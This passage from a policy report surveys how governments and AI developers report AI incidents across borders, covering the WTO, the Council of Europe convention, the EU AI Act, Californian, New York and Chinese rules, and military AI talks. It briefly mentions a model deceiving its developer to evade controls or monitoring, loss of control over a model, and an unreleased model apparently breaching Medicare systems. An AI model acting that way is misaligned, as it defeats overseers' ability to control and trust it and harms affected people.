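The cyber directories only work if an official knows about an incident and decides to call. Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government, which could give that official information to pass on. However, most of these reports stay with the government that receives them. Governments are required to tell each other much less. They must give notice of some draft AI rules, and a treaty that would require them to exchange information has not entered into force.

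### Draft AI rules at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers mandatory rules about product characteristics and how companies make products. A government that plans such a rule must notify other members through the WTO's secretariat if the rule could significantly affect their trade and does not follow an international standard. It must give notice while it can still change the draft, allow time for comments, discuss them on request and take them into account. In an urgent case involving safety, health or national security, it may adopt the rule first and notify members immediately afterwards.

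The European Union notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021, seven months after the European Commission proposed it. China notified the WTO of a draft standard for labelling AI-generated content, with both visible labels and markers hidden in the file. The WTO distributed China's notice on 17 October 2024 and members had until 16 December to comment, the 60 days that the responsible WTO committee recommends. The Bureau of Philippine Standards' *Notice to Stakeholders* (2024) passed a summary of the notice on to Philippine companies and invited their views. These companies could therefore object to the Chinese rule before it took effect in September 2025.

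Azevedo (2025) treats the agreement as a way to keep national AI rules from diverging, and uses the EU's AI Act as a case study. She also examines "specific trade concerns", which members raise in committee about each other's rules. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, notes that WTO discussions of AI have mostly been about electronic commerce, while the committee on technical barriers was already discussing rules for digital products.

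Governments send more than 4,000 notices a year through this system, on products of every kind. As with the radio rules, a government that wants early warning of foreign rules has reason to announce its own. A government that fails to give notice risks complaints in committee or a formal trade dispute.

The agreement excludes services, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI model that people use over the internet is a product or a service. It also lets members withhold information if they consider that disclosure would harm their essential security interests. In principle it covers the laws of American states, because the federal government must ensure that their technical regulations are notified too. But a law that tells developers to report incidents regulates their conduct more than their products, so it may fall outside the agreement.

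The Australian government can learn from a WTO notice that another government intends to regulate AI agents, but not that one of those agents has entered an Australian server, because the agreement covers rules, not accidents.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure that AI is developed and used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two of its articles oblige governments to share information.

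Article 24 requires each party to report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The report describes what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and address the risks from private companies, in a format the conference will decide. These reports are more like the yearly reports on biology than nuclear notifications, since they cover laws and policies and no event triggers them.

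Article 25 comes closer to covering incidents. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, for better or worse. This includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention mostly excludes systems that developers have not yet released, but it makes an exception for this exchange of information. Few other AI rules cover experimental models, and a model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused the Medicare breach.

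The duty is also weak because the convention sets no deadline, does not require states to name a contact point, and leaves each government to judge what is appropriate. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds no procedure, though it encourages parties to invite states that have signed the convention but not ratified it to share information too. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

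None of this binds anyone yet, because the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. If the fifth ratification came in mid-January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027, and the first reports under Article 24 would be due by May 2029.

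In Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a good reputation by signing a binding treaty whose institutions have yet to start work. Portfolio adds that ratification may require parliamentary votes and new national rules, and that a functioning conference could develop shared expectations that governments would find harder to avoid. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory still may not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

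The United States signed the convention in September 2024. Australia helped negotiate it but has not signed, so even if the convention had been in force, it would have given Australia no right to information about the Medicare breach. China did not take part in the negotiations.

### Duties on developers

Developers face more specific rules than governments do. These are the main ones that cover AI incidents in the EU, the United States and China.

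| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does it reach another state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to the authority of the EU country where the incident happened | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, within the EU, through the European Commission |
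| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | To national authorities in the EU, "as appropriate" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | A serious incident or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No route of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The office may inform the US federal government |
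| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Not required |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, 2025 | Network operator, usually to the provincial cyberspace office | A cyber incident above a set level of seriousness | 4 hours for most private operators | Not required |

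Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad, but a near miss does not count because one of these harms must occur.

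Under Article 73, the longest deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it has already established that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and it may send an incomplete report first. The Commission has drafted guidance and a reporting template and consulted on them until 7 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission also asked how the duty should fit with reporting rules that companies already follow.

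Suppose a Canadian company supplies AI software that controls traffic lights in Lisbon, Madrid and São Paulo, and a fault contributes to a fatal crash in Lisbon. The company must report to the Portuguese authority within ten days. Whether or not Portugal has acted, it must immediately notify the European Commission through an alert system that EU countries already use for dangerous products. Spain can then check its own traffic lights. São Paulo runs the same software, but nobody has a duty to tell Brazil, and the AI Act does not require anyone to inform the Canadian government.

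The EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, reproduced with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American or Chinese developer may therefore have to tell Brussels about an incident before it tells its own government.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The article doesn't specify how many days developers have to report, so Schwab and colleagues classify it as incomplete, although the EU can fine developers that fail to report.

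The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets the reporting deadlines that the Act leaves out. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

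Near misses get less attention in the Code. According to Schwab and colleagues, a near miss matters mainly if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially undermined the safety case for its model. The developer would then update its safety documents, and the AI Office would learn of the near miss from the update, so the developer decides whether anyone else hears about it.

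### The EU's 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 covers the same systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates. The Omnibus did not postpone the Article 55 duty on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

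The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence must report serious incidents directly to it, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains. Such systems include certain ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The deadlines stay the same. The change gives one office a fuller view of the largest developers, which usually supply both the model and the product. A foreign government would also have one office to ask instead of 27 sets of national authorities.

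### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

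A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain causes, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

California's threshold is much higher than the EU's in most respects, and an intrusion that injures nobody would rarely meet it. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not have to be reported until somebody was hurt, whereas signatories of the EU Code have to report the theft itself. The fourth category, however, requires no harm, so a Californian official could learn about a deceptive model before it had done any damage. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not cover that case.

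The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. A foreign government could read it, but it would arrive much too late to serve as a warning and would not identify the company.

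New York's law covers only large developers. Since amendments in early 2026, it has largely followed California's definitions, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. Neither law requires anyone to notify a foreign government, which is unsurprising because American states leave most foreign relations to the federal government. But without a clear federal reporting duty, the federal government depends on what the states decide to send it.

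### Chinese incident rules

China has no general law on AI incidents and relies on its rules for networks and online content. In September 2025 its Cyberspace Administration issued measures, effective that November, that require companies that run networks to report cyber incidents according to their seriousness. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. Provincial offices must pass the most serious cases to the national administration within another hour. The company must send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

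An AI company that loses data or suffers an intrusion must report it under these measures, like any other network operator. But the official scale is based mainly on the systems disrupted, the people affected and the money lost, so a model that evaded its developer's controls without causing such damage would not register on it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require a provider that discovers its service has produced illegal content to stop the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The rules set no deadline in hours. Much of what they count as illegal content is political, so a report under them could mean something quite different from a European one.

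China's four-hour deadline is far shorter than any in the EU or American rules on AI. A government that receives reports so early is well placed to warn other governments, but the rules do not require it to.

### Half of twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own

Schwab and colleagues found that most reporting provisions outside the United States and China name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Among the 21 without a clear deadline, some use words such as "promptly" or "in a reasonable timeframe", some leave the deadline to rules that have not been written, and some do not mention timing.

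| How the rule treats time | Examples |
|---|---|
| A number of hours or days | Six hours in two Indian cybersecurity guidelines; 72 hours for Brazilian courts that use generative AI |
| Immediate or prompt, with no number | South Korea's guidance for financial companies; Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| Left to a later decision | Brazil's draft AI bill, under which sectoral authorities would set the period |

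Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and the researchers found no duty in Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. They also logged 78 cases in which they looked for a reporting duty in an instrument and found none. That figure depends partly on how many documents each government has published, so the number of jurisdictions is the better measure.

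Nine provisions put the reporting duty on the company that built the model or system. Only three of these, all European, are binding and in force. Elsewhere the duty falls on banks, online platforms, public bodies or suppliers to the state, which may not know why the model failed. For example, a Korean bank can report that its AI system approved fraudulent loans, but the developer is more likely to know whether other banks' systems have the same fault.

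Several governments use existing reporting systems for AI incidents, so what gets reported depends on what each system covers. Financial regulators receive reports of suspicious transactions, and data protection authorities receive reports of leaked personal data. Even a serious AI incident may go unreported if it involves neither. Israel has adapted its reporting trigger so that financial institutions must report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India has added AI-assisted attacks to the events to be reported to its cyber agency within six hours.

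None of the provisions calls for combining reports from several companies. If the same weakness caused small failures in five models, each developer would see only its own failures, and no authority in the study is responsible for comparing them.

The study excludes military instruments and anything adopted after 30 July 2026, and its results are a working draft. A separate survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), had similar results. It assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and there were particularly clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. The scores are not meant to rank countries.

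### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Some developers also publish information voluntarily. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, through its Hiroshima Process. One of the code's eleven actions is for companies to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have joined a wider group of countries that supports the process.

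The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it in February 2025. The questionnaire covers subjects including how a company identifies risks, secures its models, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD published the first answers that April. About twenty organisations had filed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and a large Japanese group that included NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek did not file in the first round.

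Because the answers are public, they cross borders more easily than any incident report. They are also free text, so one company may describe its testing in pages of detail while another offers a few general sentences. The OECD does not check whether either is accurate. A reader can learn that a developer has a team for handling incidents, but not how many incidents it handled last year or how long it took to warn the victims.

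The filings would be more useful if they included a few questions with specific answers, such as how many serious incidents the company reported to any government during the year, the median time from discovery to notice, and whom a foreign government should contact in an emergency. A listed contact would have helped the person at OpenAI who was looking for an address in September 2026, and perhaps Services Australia too. Companies that answered honestly might look worse than those that left the questions blank, which is a common weakness of voluntary reporting.

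### Safety institutes

National AI safety institutes have more technical knowledge than most ministries. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya, Australia and the EU, formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The institutes have tested models together, including AI agents, and compared methods. The American and British institutes have also jointly tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release.

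These are exchanges of test results and expertise. The network does not require members to warn each other about incidents, and the institutes often cannot compel companies to report incidents to them. Schwab and colleagues found that of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given that body the power to act on its findings. The British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

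Because this access is voluntary, it also limits what an institute can share. A company that lets officials examine an unreleased model normally expects them to keep the results confidential, and an institute that told a foreign partner about a weakness without permission might lose access to the company's next model. The network is still a plausible place to start, because its members could agree on standard wording for warnings and ask companies to accept it as a condition of joint testing.

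### What a regulator may pass on

The EU has the clearest legal route for sending an incident report abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code, but allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office has a cooperation arrangement with Singapore, signed in 2024, that covers the exchange of information on AI safety. Such an arrangement would have to guarantee the confidentiality Article 78 requires before it could be used to share confidential incident reports.

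Article 78's confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. Officials may have meant this mainly for cooperation inside the EU. Even if they did, a short message that an AI system has a dangerous fault, without technical secrets, would hardly breach a rule that exists to protect trade secrets. In the traffic light case, the Commission could probably warn Brazil without a new agreement, but it would have no obligation to.

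Product safety offers a precedent. Since 2006 the Commission has told the Chinese authorities about dangerous consumer goods made in China so that they can trace the manufacturers. A similar arrangement could cover AI products, although sharing information about a model that can break into computers raises more national security concerns than sharing information about an unsafe toy.

The state office in California may inform the federal government about a report, and the federal government may then decide whether to inform anyone else. Neither has to act, and concern about trade secrets or national security could stop a report at either step.

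Chinese law blocks some warnings to other countries. China's 2021 regulations on software vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also prohibit anyone from sharing information about undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals, other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory found that an AI agent had exploited an unknown flaw in an American company's software, it could tell that company but not a foreign government that used the software. China's Data Security Law also requires organisations to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies.

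These laws generally don't prevent a developer from warning a foreign victim itself, as OpenAI eventually did, but they don't require the official who receives a report to inform other affected countries. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does require this among EU members. A company must state in its first alert, within 24 hours, whether the incident could have effects across borders, and the authority must then inform the other EU countries concerned where appropriate. An AI law could require the same statement and extend the duty to inform to countries outside the EU, while allowing the authority to leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

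## Military AI: declarations, UN resolutions and weapons reviews

The reporting rules for AI developers largely leave out the armed forces. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Governments have dealt with military AI in separate declarations, UN debates and arms talks. There they have promised a good deal about how they will use it, such as testing systems and keeping commanders responsible, but far less about what they will tell each other.

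### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. According to Wang in the South China Morning Post, 45 countries joined the effort that November, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number of endorsers at 54 by March 2024.

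Endorsers accept ten measures, such as testing military AI throughout its life, training the people who use it, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures cover payroll software as well as weapons and are not legally binding.

In one of the six commitments that end the declaration, endorsers promise to publicise their support and "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. They did not agree on what is appropriate, when to publish it or in what form, so a defence ministry could keep the promise by posting a paragraph on its website. The promise would fail every part of Schwab and colleagues' test for a reporting duty.

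Another measure asks that the data, methods and documentation behind a system be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that this gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to audit. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the text, so their explanation is good evidence of what the American drafters meant.

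The endorsers met in March 2024 and planned three working groups. The process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Endorsers can still publish what they do, but the United States no longer brings them together to compare it.

### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also brings in companies and researchers. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

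| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

According to Just Security, China objected in Seoul mainly to wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese and US presidents have instead discussed human control over nuclear weapons in their own talks.

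Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 85 states attended the A Coruña summit and 35 had signed its declaration by the close. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. The signatories include three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan. The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, have not signed, and neither have India and Israel. Russia did not take part in the summit.

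The American refusal followed a change of policy. In January 2026, the US defence department released a strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepted "any lawful use" of AI. Other governments may have hesitated for a different reason. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that countries unsure of their standing with Washington, and to a lesser extent Beijing, find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose.

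The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) recommends that states voluntarily share information on their military AI policies, their oversight, and their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, "where consistent with national security". It also recommends that they explore visits to facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Incident reporting appears among the national-level recommendations, alongside audit trails and lessons learned, so an army that followed the text would record an accident with an AI system for its own use but would not have to tell neighbouring states.

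GC REAIM, a commission of experts set up through the summits, had asked for more in *Responsible by Design* (2025). RSIS finds that states left out three of the commission's five core recommendations: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to spread knowledge. Without a permanent forum, governments have no regular occasion to ask each other about the policies they publish. Supporters of the summits plan to meet next in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

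### The General Assembly asks for views

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a UN General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

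Few states responded. The Secretary-General received 49 submissions for the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn responses from 73 states. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin take the difference as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to address them. Secrecy may also have discouraged some states, although the resolution asked for opinions about risks and opportunities, not lists of systems.

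The governments that replied included transparency and confidence-building measures (CBMs) among 11 priorities for further talks. Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that states develop such measures regionally, and he recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution only convened talks, so the objection was to what those talks might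 lead to.

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information sharing. Russia rejected any binding measure. Most participants wanted further consultations but did not agree on what these should cover. In October the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", PressAfrik reported.

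None of these resolutions requires a government to disclose anything about its own forces. The submissions and speeches mainly show rivals which risks a government is willing to name. The states whose military AI worries others most can stay away, as the United States did in June.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on autonomous weapons are older and more formal. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments negotiate under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. Its mandate from 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

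The group spent much of its time debating what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only systems that identify, select and attack targets, because they feared that looser wording would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude some systems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because weapons that only injure people or destroy equipment raise similar problems.

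These details would also decide which weapons any future duty to declare autonomous weapons covered. If states had to report only systems that perform all three functions, they might not have to report a weapon that a soldier points at a group of vehicles and that then chooses one by itself.

Support grew for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts reached consensus on elements of an instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had called for negotiations. But decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single state can block them.

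Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked the review conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

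At the conference, which ended on 21 November, governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a treaty remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

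Both reactions are reasonable. The earlier mandate covered only "elements", so drafting an instrument is a step forward, but the governments that blocked a treaty mandate can block a treaty in 2028 too. Before the conference, Just Security predicted that a weak mandate would increase pressure to move the talks to the General Assembly, which can adopt texts by majority vote. States that build the weapons could then stay out of the treaty, and they would not be bound by any disclosure duty it contained.

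### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Each government carries out the main legal check on its own new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". China and Russia have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

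Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over a battlefield, recognises tanks and dives onto them. Reviewers would first ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, then whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it can be aimed at a specific military target. They would need test results showing how often the software mistakes tractors for tanks in different weather and terrain. They might conclude that the army may lawfully use the drone in open desert but not near farms. If engineers later changed the recognition software, the reviewers would have to decide whether the old test results still applied.

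Article 36 does not require a state to publish a review or show it to anyone. The state must make the determination itself, and other states are not bound by it. Governments would probably not have accepted a duty to publish, since an enemy could learn from the review in this example that the software struggles with tractors. Because reviews can be kept secret, outsiders often cannot tell whether one was thorough or took place at all. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a formal review procedure.

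Some AI systems may also escape legal review. Klare writes that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Such software proposes targets but does not fire weapons, so lawyers can disagree about whether it is a "means or method of warfare". The Pathways to Action call for legal reviews of weapons, means and methods "enabled by AI", but this does not settle whether targeting software is covered.

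Proposals to share weapons review methods would let states keep their findings private. The expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that voluntarily exchanging best practices on reviews could be beneficial, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Britain and Australia have published descriptions of their procedures. A country without a procedure can copy theirs, and other governments can ask how the same steps would work for software that changes after purchase.

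### Ten measures and how states scored them

The UN's disarmament research institute asked governments which confidence-building measures (CBMs) they would accept. Its project began with *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a survey of the risks AI poses to international security. Puscas then drew up ten possible CBMs, some with two versions, and put them to delegates from all the UN's regional groups at a closed workshop in late May 2024.

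The delegates gave each measure two scores from 1 to 4, one for political acceptability and one for likely impact. These are some of the average scores.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
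| Train other states' experts in legal reviews | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on limits for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

States liked talks between armed forces, which scored well for both impact and acceptability and do not require anyone to commit to a text. Limits on high-risk uses received the highest score for impact but a lower one for acceptability. Puscas suggests the difference may reflect the commitment such limits imply.

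New institutions scored lowest. Governments may not object to the subject itself, since exchanges between national experts on safety scored better than a new forum for the same purpose. Small delegations may lack the staff for another set of meetings, and some states feared duplicating existing talks.

The scores on legal reviews are the most relevant to disclosure. Delegates preferred helping other countries conduct reviews to describing their own, and Puscas infers that states may be less willing to share their own processes. Yet delegates more readily accepted publishing lessons from testing, which could reveal at least as much about a system. Perhaps a government that publishes best practices can choose which successes to report, while one that describes its review procedure may be asked whether it follows that procedure.

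These differences are small and nearly every measure averaged around 3, so the study shows an order of preference more than firm resistance. Puscas calls the results illustrative, since other states might have answered differently. The delegates' answers at a private workshop also don't commit their governments, and the American position has changed since then.

Participants in the discussion suggested cooperating on incident reporting, or having some way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly. This comes closer to notification than anything in the declarations. The study did not score the suggestion separately, so its results don't show how much support it would have had.

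Several states are also cautious about confidence-building measures (CBMs) because a government that wants to avoid a treaty on autonomous weapons can cite voluntary measures as proof that it is already acting. Supporters of a treaty have insisted that CBMs must not replace binding rules, while others see the measures as a goal in themselves. Britain argued in 2023 that even a treaty would need CBMs to make it work. The argument has some merit, since governments would still be unsure how others interpret a ban.

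### Policies without system details

The usual objection to disclosure is that it would show an enemy how to defeat the system. If an army reported that its drones often miss vehicles covered in snow, its opponent would know when to move. Even a list of test conditions could help the opponent, because a gap in the list may point to a weakness.

Supporters reply that governments can share policies and procedures without describing any particular system. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A rival can read it without learning how well any sensor works. Puscas's proposal on legal reviews likewise covers the steps and departments involved but leaves out sensitive information.

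Publishing rules answers the objection about weaknesses fairly well, but, like the annual biological returns, they do not show whether a government complies. Governments could add figures that reveal little about a system, such as how many AI weapons they reviewed in a year and how many they sent back for changes. Outsiders could not verify the figures, but a state that reported no reviews in a year when it displayed several new drones would face questions about whether it had reviewed them.

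Publishing a policy may also alarm other governments. The United States showed in its January 2026 strategy that it wanted fewer constraints on military AI, which was useful for others to know but not very reassuring. Such transparency lets rivals plan with better information, whether or not it makes them trust each other more.

Reporting an incident without revealing details of the system is harder. An army that tells its neighbour, as Miotto proposes, that a drone crossed the border by mistake admits that the drone can go off course, and perhaps that jamming works against it. The army could give the time, place and type of aircraft, which the neighbour probably knows already, and say that nobody ordered the flight, without explaining the cause.

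## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China both declined to endorse the 2026 summit declaration on military AI, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Each government's announcement devotes one sentence to the channel, and two months later neither had explained which incidents it would cover or who would answer a call.

### From Geneva in 2024 to Beijing in 2026

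American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China had objected to wording on the same subject in the summit text. Beijing evidently found it easier to say this to Washington alone. The Lima statement is a political commitment that each government published in its own summary of the meeting. It does not require either government to tell the other how its nuclear command works.

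AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that talks would probably start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese summary of the visit also called for better use of communication channels, including military ones, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

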